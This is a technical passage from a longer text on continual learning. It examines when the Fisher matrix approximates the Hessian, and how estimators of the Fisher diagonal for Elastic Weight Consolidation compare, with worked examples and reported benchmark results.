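$$H=F+\frac1N\sum_n\sum_c r_{n,c}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_c(x_n,\theta).$$

Each term in the sum is a prediction error times the curvature of one network output. The sum can be small because the errors are small, because they cancel across examples, or because the outputs hardly curve as the weights change. In some networks the diagonal of the sum is also zero, and EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher. A zero gradient doesn't ensure any of these conditions, but it does affect whether a quadratic centred at the trained weights describes the old loss.

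### Small prediction errors

Kunstner and colleagues bound the distance between the two matrices. Let $\beta$ be the largest curvature, upward or downward, that any output has in any direction at the current weights. All eigenvalues of $\nabla^2_\theta f_c$ then lie between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, and multiplying by an error $r_{n,c}$ scales that range by $|r_{n,c}|$. Adding up the terms gives

$$\|H-F\|\le\beta\cdot\frac1N\sum_n\sum_c|r_{n,c}|,$$

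where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue. The right-hand side therefore limits the error in the curvature along every direction. (The paper prints the left-hand side squared, but its proof gives the bound without the square.)

For softmax cross-entropy, the absolute errors on one example add up to $2(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. The bound is then $2\beta$ times the average total probability that the model assigns to the wrong classes. If that average is 1%, the Fisher and the Hessian differ by at most $0.02\beta$ in any direction.

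The bound ignores cancellation. In the two-weight network $f=abx$ from the previous section, $\beta=1$ and the bound is 0.5 for both the original and the lowered targets, while the true differences are 0 and 0.4. For a large network, $\beta$ is also usually unknown.

For cross-entropy, the gap between the Fisher and the Hessian can be small in absolute terms but still a large fraction of the Fisher. As a classifier becomes confident, its prediction errors shrink, but so does the factor $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ inside the Fisher. Suppose a two-class model with parameters $a$ and $b$ has logit $ab$ for class 1 and 0 for class 2, and every training example belongs to class 1. With $a=b=2$, the model gives the right class a probability of 0.982. Every entry of $F$ is 0.071, and the residual term in the Hessian subtracts 0.018 from the off-diagonal entries, which is a quarter of their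 size. With $a=b=3$, the training loss is about 150 times lower, yet the residual term is still 11% of the size of the Fisher's entries.

Squared error works better because the errors do not appear in $F$, so $F$ need not shrink with them. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) studies the limiting case of regression at the optimal point, where only the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian remains. The Hessian and the Fisher therefore have the same eigenvalues and rank there.

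A language model's errors on ordinary text are not small, because many next words are unpredictable. The loss curves that Meterez and colleagues fitted for their 150-million-weight model level off at about 2.5, or a typical probability of about 8% for the correct token. For such a model, $F$ can be close to $H$ only if the errors cancel or the outputs hardly curve.

### Errors that cancel

As the previous section showed, the residual term averages to zero over labels drawn from the model. If the model is well-specified and its weights have their true values, the labels in the data come from the model, so each entry of the residual term is sampling noise that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ independent examples. If the product of an error and a second derivative is typically about 1 in size, the entry is about 0.01 in size with 10,000 examples.

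Kunstner and colleagues separate the two requirements in this argument. Some setting of the weights must reproduce the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data for training to find it. They think machine-learning models rarely meet both. A large network may be flexible enough to meet the first but still fail the second, because it can memorise the training labels, including their noise. Its training errors are then small, and for squared error $F$ is close to the Hessian of the training loss. But its errors on new examples of the same task can remain large and need not cancel, so $F$ may not be close to the Hessian on the data where we want to preserve the old skill.

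A small model shows what happens when the first requirement fails. Let the prediction be $f=e^{wx}$ with one weight $w$, and take two training inputs, $x=1$ and $x=-1$, with the same target $t$. The two predictions always multiply to 1, so the model can fit both examples only if $t=1$. For any $t$ below 2, the best weight is $w=0$, where the model predicts 1 for both inputs. With unit noise variance, the curvatures there are

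$$F=1,\qquad R=1-t,\qquad H=2-t.$$

| Target $t$ | Prediction error | Fisher | Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

In every row of the table, the gradient is zero and $w=0$ is the global minimum, but the Fisher is a third too small in the second row and five times too large in the third. Repeating each example a thousand times would not change these numbers. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) correctly lists near-perfect predictions on all training examples as a case where the residual term is negligible, but adds that this case arises at local minima. A zero total gradient does not guarantee such predictions, because the gradient is a sum over examples and can be zero while every individual error is large.

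In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White proposed a test for misspecification based on the equality. In a correctly specified model, the average outer product of the scores at the observed labels should match the Hessian at the maximum-likelihood estimate. White's information matrix test multiplies the difference between the two by $\sqrt N$. The entries of the result are approximately normal with mean zero if the model is correct, so large values are evidence of misspecification. In the second row of the table, the squared scores average 0.25 and the Hessian is 1.5, and the difference of 1.25 does not shrink with more data. The test performs poorly in small samples.

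White's test uses the observed labels, so it compares $H$ with the empirical Fisher, and a model can fail it even when $F=H$. For example, if a linear regression model assumes a noise variance of 1 but the true variance is 4, the empirical Fisher is about four times $H$. But $F=H$ still holds, because a linear model has no residual term.

A model can perform well and still be misspecified. Kunstner and colleagues fitted logistic regression to three artificial datasets, one that matched the model's assumptions and two that did not. Accuracy was 73% on the matching dataset and at least 85% on the other two. The Fisher equals the Hessian in all three cases because the logits are linear in the weights. Misspecification affects the approximation only when the outputs are nonlinear in the weights, and only to the extent that the errors correlate with the outputs' curvature.

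### Outputs that hardly curve

The remaining factor in the residual term is the curvature of the outputs. Hong and colleagues cite the theory of very wide networks. With suitable initialisation and small learning steps, each weight in such a network moves so little that the output stays close to its linear approximation at the starting point throughout training. The output's second derivatives with respect to the weights are then close to zero, so $H$ is close to $F$ even while the errors are large.

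Networks of practical size move away from the tangent at their starting point, but they may stay near a tangent taken later in training. Meterez and colleagues tested this in the experiment from the first section. Besides the quadratic expansion of the loss, they trained a version that replaces the network with its tangent but keeps the exact cross-entropy. This version drops only the network's own curvature, so it shows how much that curvature matters along the training path. The table gives, for 64 sequences per update, the share of the full run over which each version predicted the fall in the loss to within 10%. The maximum share is 10%.

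| Start of the expansion | Tangent network, exact loss | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of training | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 8.4% |

Late in training, the curvature of the network's outputs as a function of its weights had little effect on how the loss fell. This supports dropping the residual term even for a model with large prediction errors, at least while training continues on the same kind of text.

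### What a zero gradient secures

The Fisher can be close to the Hessian at weights where the loss is still falling, and the table of targets above shows that the two can be far apart at an exact minimum. The gradient matters because a penalty such as $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$ leaves out the linear term of the Taylor expansion, which is not zero if training stops early.

Suppose the old loss has slope 0.01 and curvature 0.001 in one direction. Its lowest point is then $0.01/0.001=10$ units away, and the loss there is lower by $0.01^2/(2\cdot0.001)=0.05$. The penalty treats the stopping point as the lowest point, so it adds $\tfrac12\cdot0.001\cdot10^2=0.05$ for a move that lowers the old loss by the same amount. The mistake is harmless in a direction of high curvature, because with curvature 10 the same slope puts the minimum only 0.001 away.

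When training stops before reaching a minimum, the loss still slopes along many directions of low curvature. For a quadratic loss, the improvement still available along an eigenvector of the Hessian is half the squared slope divided by the eigenvalue. Meterez and colleagues estimated the ratio of squared slope to eigenvalue at the end of training, after rescaling the weights as the optimiser Adam does. The ratio fell slowly from the directions of highest curvature to those of lowest, roughly as $i^{-0.1}$ to $i^{-0.2}$ for the $i$-th eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton matrix and $i^{-0.3}$ to $i^{-0.6}$ for the Hessian. Since far more directions have low curvature than high, most of the available improvement lies in the low-curvature ones.

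Early stopping can also leave the Hessian with negative eigenvalues. For such cases, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) recommends the Gauss-Newton matrix with a small multiple of the identity added, which makes every eigenvalue positive. The resulting penalty is usable but still lacks the linear term. One could add that term by storing the gradient, which takes one number per weight. In nearly flat directions, however, the minimum of the corrected quadratic may lie well outside the region where the expansion holds.

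Weight decay leaves the task loss $L$ with a nonzero gradient even when training converges fully. It adds $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, so training ends where $\nabla L=-\alpha\theta$, and the Hessian of the full training objective is $H+\alpha I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-weight network with its original targets, whose mean is 1, setting $\alpha=0.1$ moves the minimum from $ab=1$ to $a=b=\sqrt{0.9}$, where the network predicts 0.9. The errors then have a mean of $-0.1$, so they no longer cancel.

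| Direction | Fisher | Hessian of the task loss | Hessian with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights up together | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| One up, the other down | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The Fisher is accurate in the steep direction but gives zero curvature in the flat one, where half of the true curvature comes from the residual term and half from the weight decay. To describe the full training objective, one adds the weight-decay coefficient $\alpha$ to every diagonal entry of the Fisher. This hardly changes the curvature in steep directions and may account for most of it in flat ones.

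### The diagonal in piecewise-linear networks

As noted in the previous section, the diagonals of $H$ and $F$ agree in a ReLU network whose layers each have their own weights, even when the network fits the data poorly. The same holds for feedforward networks with any piecewise-linear units.

1. Pick one weight $w$, which connects unit $j$ to unit $k$ of the next layer, and hold all the others fixed. The activation $a_j$ of unit $j$ comes from earlier layers, so it does not depend on $w$.
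2. The input to unit $k$ is $w\,a_j$ plus terms without $w$, which is a linear function of $w$.
3. Each unit multiplies its input by a constant slope (0 or 1 for a ReLU) as long as the input stays on the same side of the kink. A small enough change in $w$ therefore passes through unit $k$ linearly.
4. Every later layer forms weighted sums and applies more such units, so the outputs are linear in $w$ too. Hence $\partial^2f_c/\partial w^2=0$ for every output.

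The diagonal entry of the residual term for $w$ is a sum of errors multiplied by these zeros, so $H_{ww}=G_{ww}$, and $G_{ww}=F_{ww}$ for the common losses. The argument does not depend on the labels or the gradient, so it holds at any weights, trained or not, except exactly at a kink. It also holds when all the weights of a layer change together, because the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity are jointly linear in them. Each layer's block of the residual term is therefore zero, and only entries that link different layers can be nonzero.

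Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, derive the same result by working backwards through the layers. Let $\mathcal H_\lambda$ be the second derivatives of one example's loss with respect to the inputs $h_\lambda$ of the units in layer $\lambda$. Then

$$\mathcal H_\lambda=B_\lambda W_{\lambda+1}^\top\mathcal H_{\lambda+1}W_{\lambda+1}B_\lambda+D_\lambda,$$

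where $W_{\lambda+1}$ holds the next layer's weights, $B_\lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes, and $D_\lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries multiply each unit's second derivative by the slope of the loss with respect to its activation. The recursion for the Gauss-Newton matrix is the same without $D_\lambda$. Piecewise-linear units have second derivative zero, so $D_\lambda$ vanishes and the two recursions give the same blocks.

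The sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal entries, so this result also implies that in these networks the eigenvalues of $H$ and $F$ have the same sum, and those of the residual term sum to zero. Any negative curvature that the residual term contributes comes with an equal amount of positive curvature. Botev and colleagues conclude that such a network has no smooth local maxima, except in regions where the loss is constant.

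The proof breaks wherever a single weight enters the outputs through a curved function.

With smooth units such as tanh, $D_\lambda$ is not zero, and its size depends on the errors. For example, the one-weight model $e^{wx}$ has a diagonal entry of 1.5 in the Hessian and 1 in the Fisher. In any network without shared weights, $D_\lambda$ is still zero for weights in the last layer, because the logits are linear in them.

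**Attention.** A transformer's attention layer replaces each token's representation with a weighted average over the tokens. The query and key weights determine the averaging weights through a softmax, and the value weights determine what is averaged. *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?* (Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh, 2024) derives the Hessian of one such layer under squared error. The residual term's block for the value weights is zero because the layer is linear in them, while the blocks for the query and key weights are nonzero because they contain second derivatives of the softmax. In a stack of layers, the output is no longer linear in the value weights of earlier layers, whose effects pass through later softmaxes, so their blocks can be nonzero too. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) extends the derivation to a full transformer block, including its normalisation and feedforward layers.

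The result can fail when layers share weights. If the two-weight network uses the same weight $w$ in both layers, its output $w^2x$ has second derivative $2x$ in $w$. At $w=1$, with the lowered targets of the previous section, the Fisher is 4 and the Hessian is 4.8. Recurrent networks share weights in this way, as do language models that use one matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. Convolutional layers reuse weights only within a layer, so the result still holds for them.

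Even where the diagonals of the Fisher and the Hessian match, they match only at the weights where they were computed. When a weight moves far enough to push units across the kinks in their activation functions, the slope of the output changes, and neither matrix reflects that change.

### Directions without curvature

The conditions so far concern whether $F$ matches $H$. Large networks also have very many directions in which both are close to zero. In those directions the match is of little use, because the quadratic gives almost no information about how the loss behaves.

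Some of these directions follow from a bound on the Fisher's rank. With $C$ classes, the factor $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$ has rank at most $C-1$ on each example, so the Fisher over $N$ examples has rank at most $N(C-1)$. For a ten-class classifier with 28 million weights and 50,000 training images, the rank is at most 450,000, so the Fisher curvature is zero along at least 98% of the directions in weight space. A short move along such a direction leaves every predicted probability on the training inputs unchanged to first order, so the gradient along it is also zero, whatever the errors are.

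Other flat directions come from symmetry and redundancy. Doubling all the incoming weights of a ReLU unit and halving its outgoing weights does not change the network's function, so each ReLU unit adds at least one flat direction. If a unit is never active on the data, its weights don't affect the network's outputs on that data. If two units are identical, moving outgoing weight from one to the other doesn't change the function either.

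The loss can still rise along a direction in which the matrix gives zero curvature. In the two-weight network, all pairs with $ab=1$ fit equally well, and they form a curve. At $a=b=1$ the flat direction is the tangent to that curve. Moving along the tangent to $a=1+t$ and $b=1-t$ changes the prediction to $1-t^2$ and raises the loss by $\tfrac12t^4$. The increase is 0.00005 at $t=0.1$ and 0.5 at $t=1$, while the quadratic approximation predicts zero for both.

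The case is more extreme if the target and both weights are 0. The loss is then $\tfrac12a^2b^2$, and $F$ and $H$ are zero matrices, as they would be for a loss that does not depend on the weights. Changing either weight alone leaves the loss at 0, but changing both to 1 raises it to 0.5.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models of this kind. It describes a minimum by how fast the volume of weights with loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. At an ordinary minimum with $d$ weights, the volume shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. For the valley $ab=1$ within a bounded region, it shrinks as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, as if the model had one weight instead of two. At degenerate points the exponent depends on higher-order terms of the loss, so second derivatives do not determine it in general. Any method that summarises an old task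 by a matrix at one point has this limitation, whether the matrix is $F$ or the exact $H$.

### Measured spectra

Early measurements of the Hessian came from image classifiers. Meterez and colleagues summarise several papers from 2018 to 2020, including work by Papyan and by Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, which found that the Hessian of a trained classifier has many small eigenvalues and a few outliers, about as many as there are classes. *A New Perspective on Shampoo's Preconditioner* (2024) cites a 2021 study by Sankar and colleagues as finding that the Gauss-Newton part closely tracks the whole Hessian during training.

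Hong and colleagues tested how much replacing the Hessian affects influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one removed a training example, and which need the inverse of the Hessian. They trained small networks with tanh units on 1,617 images of handwritten digits. They replaced the Hessian in stages, first by the Gauss-Newton matrix, which drops the residual term, then by a version without interactions between layers, and finally by K-FAC, which approximates each layer's block as a product of two smaller matrices. Better approximations consistently gave better influence estimates. Most of the error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues rather than from dropping the residual term, even in networks with smooth units.

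Meterez and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on a language model. They estimated the spectra of the Fisher and the Hessian of their transformer at 10%, 50% and 100% of training. They averaged over 10 million tokens, and using 100 million made no significant difference. Their method resolves eigenvalues down to about 1.5 million times smaller than the largest.

For the unscaled matrices, the largest eigenvalues of $H$ and $G$ agreed at every batch size. With small and medium batches, the number of these large eigenvalues was close to the vocabulary size of 8,192, and their eigenvectors lay mostly in the final layer, which produces the logits. The logits are linear in that layer's weights, so the residual term has a zero block there, which probably explains part of the agreement.

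The spectra differ in the tail, where the $i$-th eigenvalue falls roughly as $i^{-0.96}$ for the Gauss-Newton matrix and $i^{-0.65}$ for the Hessian. Between the hundred-thousandth and ten-millionth eigenvalues, that is about an 83-fold drop for $G$ and a 20-fold drop for $H$. So the residual term seems to matter most where the curvature is small, though the Hessian estimates also have wider error bands there. The Hessian also has negative eigenvalues, which the Fisher cannot reproduce. When the weights were rescaled as Adam does, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at 64 sequences per update and much larger at 1,024. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the first weight matrix of the feedforward layers, and the researchers suspect the cause is units that almost never switch on.

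Two matrices can have the same eigenvalues but different diagonal entries for every weight. For example, a matrix with curvature only along the first weight has the same spectrum as one with equal curvature only along the second. For a penalty on individual weights, it would be more useful to compare the diagonals of $F$ and $H$, which can't be determined from their spectra.

Granziol and Juarev measured how much of a language model's curvature lies outside the layer blocks. They multiplied the Hessian of Qwen-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, by random vectors, then repeated the multiplication with the interactions between layers removed. On average, the difference between the two products was 94% of the size of the full product. For a 1.3-billion-weight coding model that they had fine-tuned, it was 121%, and the two products pointed in almost unrelated directions. Even in a piecewise-linear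 network, the Fisher can differ from the Hessian in the entries between layers. But the experiment used the whole Hessian, so it doesn't show how much of the cross-layer curvature the Fisher would have captured.

Granziol and Juarev also found that the measured spectrum depends on the step size used in the finite-difference products. For a model with 160 million weights, isolated large eigenvalues appeared for step sizes between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ they disappeared, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix.

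## Computing the Fisher: model labels, training labels and batches

EWC needs one number per weight, the weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher at the end of the old task. Van de Ven notes that Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe in detail how they computed it and released no official code. Other researchers wrote their own versions, and many of these do not compute the matrix that approximates the Hessian.

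For a weight $i$, $g_n(y)$ is the derivative of $\log p_\theta(y|x_n)$ with respect to that weight, and $p_n(y)$ is the trained model's probability for label $y$ on input $x_n$. The Fisher's diagonal entry $F_{ii}$ is the average of $g_n(y)^2$ over the inputs and over labels drawn from $p_n$. Van de Ven compares five ways of computing or approximating it.

### Five estimators

In the table, $C$ is the number of classes and $y_n$ is the training label. The last estimator splits the data into $K=N/b$ batches $B$ of $b$ examples each.

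| Estimator | Formula | Gradients needed | As an estimate of $F_{ii}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\frac1N\sum_n\sum_y p_n(y)\,g_n(y)^2$ | $N\times C$ | No error on the training inputs |
| Exact on a random subset $S$ of $m$ inputs | $\frac1m\sum_{n\in S}\sum_y p_n(y)\,g_n(y)^2$ | $m\times C$ | Unbiased, with noise from the choice of inputs |
| One sampled label | $\frac1N\sum_n g_n(\hat y_n)^2$, with $\hat y_n$ drawn from $p_n$ | $N$ | Unbiased, with noise from the labels |
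| Training label (the empirical Fisher) | $\frac1N\sum_n g_n(y_n)^2$ | $N$ | Biased |
| Squared batch gradients | $\frac1K\sum_B\left(\frac1b\sum_{n\in B}g_n(y_n)\right)^2$ | $K$, one per batch | Biased, and usually much too small |

The exact method takes a lot of compute when there are many classes. For handwritten digits, it takes ten gradients per image. For the language model of Meterez and colleagues, each predicted token would require one gradient for each of the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary.

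Sampling one label per input removes the factor $C$ but adds noise, which is largest when the model is confident. If the one-weight classifier from the section on the Hessian gives class 1 a probability of 0.99, its Fisher information is $0.99\cdot0.01=0.0099$. The sampled label is class 1 in 99% of draws, which contribute $0.01^2=0.0001$ each, and class 0 in the other 1%, which contribute $0.99^2\approx0.98$ each. Almost the whole Fisher comes from these rare draws. With 500 such inputs, only about five draws produce the unlikely label, and the standard error of the estimate is 44% of the true value. The exact method avoids this noise because it weights both labels by their probabilities on every input.

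Drawing many labels per input reduces the noise, but Kunstner and colleagues point out that this repeats the most computationally demanding part of the calculation for each label. Computing the Jacobian of the outputs once per input and using the closed formula $J_n^\top(\operatorname{diag}(p_n)-p_np_n^\top)J_n$ takes less computation. They also warn against using the model's most likely label instead of a random one, as some implementations do. In the example above, this gives 0.0001, which is 99 times too small. For squared error, the most likely answer is the prediction itself, so the gradient and the estimate are always zero.

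### Why training labels are not a sample from the model

The empirical Fisher resembles the one-label estimator, but it uses the training label instead of a label sampled from the model. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it for EWC because the exact Fisher takes a lot of computation and because the predictions of a well-trained model should approach the true distribution of labels. The first reason is weak, since one sampled label takes the same number of gradients as one training label. The second needs the conditions from the previous section, a well-specified model and enough data to find its true weights. Without them, adding data does not help, because the empirical Fisher converges to an average over the true label distribution, which is a different quantity from $F$.

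The size of the error is easy to work out for two classes. Suppose that at some input the model gives class 1 a probability $p$ and the true probability is $q$. The squared score with respect to the logit averages $p(1-p)$ over the model's labels and $q(1-q)+(q-p)^2$ over the true ones. The difference is

$$(q-p)(1-2p).$$

The Fisher and the empirical Fisher agree on average for an input only if the model's probability $p$ for a class equals the true probability $q$, or if the model gives both classes equal probability. If $p=0.9$ and $q=0.99$, the Fisher weights the input by 0.09 and the empirical Fisher weights it by 0.018 on average. The empirical Fisher therefore makes the input's contribution to the importance five times too small, even though the model's answer is correct in 99% of cases.

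Kunstner and colleagues showed the effect with the three logistic regressions described in the previous section, each on 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters. Logistic regression is well-specified if the clusters have the same covariance, and in that case the empirical Fisher gave nearly the same quadratic as the Fisher at the minimum. The empirical Fisher gave a badly wrong quadratic on the two misspecified datasets. In the first, one cluster had three times the variance of the other. In the second, the two coordinates were negatively correlated in one cluster and positively correlated in the other.

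For squared error with unit noise variance and one output, the Fisher is the plain average of $J_n^\top J_n$. The empirical Fisher is

$$\tilde F=\frac1N\sum_nr_n^2\,J_n^\top J_n,$$

where $r_n$ is the prediction error on example $n$. It weights each example by its squared error, so it goes to zero as a network approaches interpolation, while $F$ does not.

In the two-weight network with targets 0.5 and 1.5, every entry of $F$ and $H$ is 1. Both squared errors are 0.25, so every entry of $\tilde F$ is 0.25. If both targets were 1, the network would fit them perfectly and $\tilde F$ would be zero, but $F$ and $H$ would be unchanged. A penalty built on $\tilde F$ would then let the weights move freely.

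Part of this error comes from assuming a noise variance of 1 when the errors are smaller. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the mean squared error, here 0.25. With that variance, $F$ and $H$ are divided by 0.25 and $\tilde F$ by $0.25^2$, so every entry of all three matrices is 4. But fitting the variance makes the matrices equal only if the size of the errors is unrelated to the Jacobians. One of the regression datasets of Kunstner and colleagues has targets $y=x+\tfrac12x^2$ plus noise of variance 1, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The best straight-line fit has a mean squared error of 1.5, and its largest errors lie at extreme values of $x$, where the Jacobian for the slope is also large. The empirical Fisher overstates the curvature for the slope by a factor of 3.5 with the assumed variance of 1, and still by a factor of 2.3 with the fitted variance.

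Some researchers defend the empirical Fisher as a Gauss-Newton matrix. The algebra is correct if the network's output is the probability of the training label and the loss is $-\log$. The earlier example with the softmax inside the network used this split, and its values of 0.04 and 0.64 are the squared scores for the two labels. Kunstner and colleagues object that the slope of $-\log p$ is never zero for any probability $p$, so the part of the Hessian that this split ignores does not vanish as the fit improves.

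Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, gives the empirical Fisher a meaning that does not involve curvature. Let $s_n$ be the score vector for training example $n$. A small displacement $\delta$ of the weights changes that example's loss by about $-s_n^\top\delta$, and the average of the squared changes is

$$\frac1N\sum_n(s_n^\top\delta)^2=\delta^\top\tilde F\,\delta.$$

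The penalty therefore keeps the loss on each old example near its old value, to first order. This holds at any weights and for any differentiable loss. But an example with a tiny gradient adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if a larger change in the weights would ruin the model's answer to it. In classifiers, this makes the importance assigned to weights shrink as the model grows more confident, a problem that *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) tries to fix.

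The same weighting gives too much influence to mislabelled examples, which the model fits badly. Wiest trained a small network on 512 points with 5% of the labels flipped. Averaged over 20 random seeds, the flipped examples contributed 78% of the empirical Fisher's trace. The Fisher does not use the training labels directly, so wrong labels affect it only through the trained weights.

### Squaring the average gradient of a batch

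Van de Ven suspects that squared batch gradients are the most common estimator in continual learning, because the popular libraries Avalanche and PyCIL use them. PyTorch's ordinary backward pass returns one gradient for a whole batch, but the other estimators square each example's gradient before averaging. Running the examples one at a time gives these separate gradients, but it is slow.

Squaring after averaging changes the result. Let $\bar g$ be the average of $g_n(y_n)$ over the training set, which is minus the slope of the training loss along the weight. The variance of $g_n(y_n)$ across examples is $\tilde F_{ii}-\bar g^2$. The mean of $b$ independently drawn examples has a variance $b$ times smaller, so its expected square is

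$$\bar g^2+\frac{\tilde F_{ii}-\bar g^2}{b}=\frac{\tilde F_{ii}}{b}+\left(1-\frac1b\right)\bar g^2.$$

At a minimum $\bar g=0$, and the estimate is $\tilde F_{ii}/b$. With batches of 128, λ has to be 128 times larger to produce the same penalty as the empirical Fisher. (Van de Ven's printed formula sums over the batch instead of averaging, which would make the estimate $b$ times larger than the empirical Fisher. The reported experiments fit the average.)

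If training stops early, the term with $\bar g^2$ matters, and it does not shrink as the batch grows. Suppose a weight has $\tilde F_{ii}=1$ and a remaining slope of 0.1. With $b=128$, the first term is 0.0078 and the $\bar g^2$ term is 0.0099, so more than half of the importance measures how far the weight still was from its optimum.

If the labels are drawn from the model, the scores average to zero for each input separately, so the cross terms between examples cancel in expectation. Multiplying the squared batch gradient by the batch size $b$ then gives an unbiased estimate of $F_{ii}$ at any weights, trained or not, so batching alone does not cause the bias. *Sophia* (2023) uses this method in an optimiser for language models, and *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) uses it to estimate curvature during reinforcement learning. Drawing the labels takes one extra forward pass. Each batch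 gives only one squared value per weight, so the estimate is noisier than one from individual gradients. For 50,000 examples in batches of 128, the standard error is about 7% if the batch averages are close to normally distributed.

### The effect on EWC

Van de Ven tested all five estimators on two standard benchmarks, Split MNIST (handwritten digits) and Split CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Each divides ten classes into five tasks of two classes, and the network has a separate output layer for each task. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 400 ReLUs was trained on the digits, and a reduced ResNet-18, a convolutional network, was trained on the photographs without pretraining. Each run took 2,000 training steps per task, and each setting was repeated with 30 random seeds. The table gives the average test accuracy over all tasks after training on the last one, in per cent with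 standard errors, for the best λ of each estimator.

| Estimator | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Training time, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 ± 0.16 | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 972 s |
| Exact, 500 inputs | 98.93 ± 0.15 | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 668 s |
| One sampled label | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 817 s |
| Training label | 99.12 ± 0.12 | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 817 s |
| Squared batch gradients, $b=128$ | 99.11 ± 0.16 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 667 s |
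| No penalty | 85.41 ± 0.88 | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 627 s |

On Split MNIST, the choice of estimator barely affected the best accuracy, but it changed the λ that achieved it. Squared batch gradients needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact Fisher did. Averaging over 128 examples accounts for about two of these orders, and using training labels in a network that fits the digits almost perfectly probably accounts for more.

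Van de Ven describes the exact Fisher as substantially better than the approximations on Split CIFAR-10, but the evidence for this is modest. The gap between the exact and the empirical Fisher is 1.63 points, about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. Each of the five estimators improved on training without a penalty by about 14 points or more, so having a penalty mattered far more than the choice of estimator.

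Using 500 inputs is the most practical option. It came within 0.34 points of the full exact calculation and added about 41 seconds to the training time, compared with 345 for the full calculation and 190 for one sampled label on every image. Each of the 500 inputs needs one gradient per class, so with two classes per task they take 1,000 gradients, while one label for each of a task's 10,000 images takes 10,000. This advantage would disappear for a model with thousands of classes, where even 500 inputs would take millions of gradients.

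Van de Ven recommends that researchers report how they compute the Fisher, avoid copying λ from another paper unless the implementation is the same, and compute the Fisher exactly, using fewer inputs instead of a cruder formula if computing time is short.

Wiest compared sampled and training labels on a larger problem. A pretrained image model learned ten tasks of 20 classes each from ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects. Wiest chose λ on separate validation images and rescaled each method's importances to an average of one, which removes differences in overall size. Over ten orders of the classes, final accuracy was 64.77% with one sampled label and 64.16% with the training label. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.21 to 1.44 points. On a sequence of three language tasks, the difference was 0.55 points, also too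 small to distinguish from noise.

The empirical Fisher is a poor estimate of the Hessian, but EWC often works about as well with it as with the true Fisher. Tuning λ corrects any error in overall scale, leaving only errors in the relative importance of weights. A single λ cannot correct errors in scale that differ between tasks, however. With squared-error loss, a task that the network fits to within 0.1 gets a penalty 100 times weaker than a similar task that it fits to within 1.

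### Recycling Adam's squared gradients

The optimiser Adam already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight, which it uses to set the size of each step. With $B_t$ for the batch at step $t$, the average is

$$v_t=\beta\,v_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\left(\frac1b\sum_{n\in B_t}g_n(y_n)\right)^2.$$

Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, propose using $v_t$ at the end of training in place of the Fisher diagonal. This requires only reading and rescaling the stored numbers. Computing the empirical Fisher took them about 21 minutes over a sequence of ten image tasks and more than four hours over ten larger ones. An earlier paper, *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020), used the square root of such a running average to measure importance.

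The recycled average has the same bias from training labels and from squaring batch gradients, and it also includes gradients from earlier weights. With the usual $\beta=0.999$, the last 1,000 steps carry about 63% of the total weight. Li and colleagues give 10,000 steps, which appears to be a slip. If the EWC penalty is part of the loss that Adam minimises, the average also includes the penalty's gradients from the second task on.

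Li and colleagues compared the methods on three benchmarks, with five runs each. Permuted MNIST shuffles the pixels of the digits differently for each task, and Split CIFAR-100 has ten tasks of ten classes. The table shows average accuracy in per cent when the network is told which task an image belongs to.

| Benchmark | Empirical Fisher | Recycled, rescaled | Recycled, not rescaled | No penalty |
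|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59 | 98.59 | 98.85 | 95.93 |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.55 | 94.47 | 92.05 | 78.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.53 | 61.82 |

With rescaling, the recycled average did slightly worse than the empirical Fisher on all three, although the text of the paper describes it as slightly better. Without rescaling, it gave no benefit on Split CIFAR-100, where the penalty was too weak, as expected from the factor $1/b$. Li and colleagues multiply the average by the number of examples $N$ and say they have no formal justification for this. The calculation above suggests a factor of $b$ to match a Fisher averaged over examples and $Nb$ to match a summed one, so $N$ is at best a starting point in a search for the right factor.

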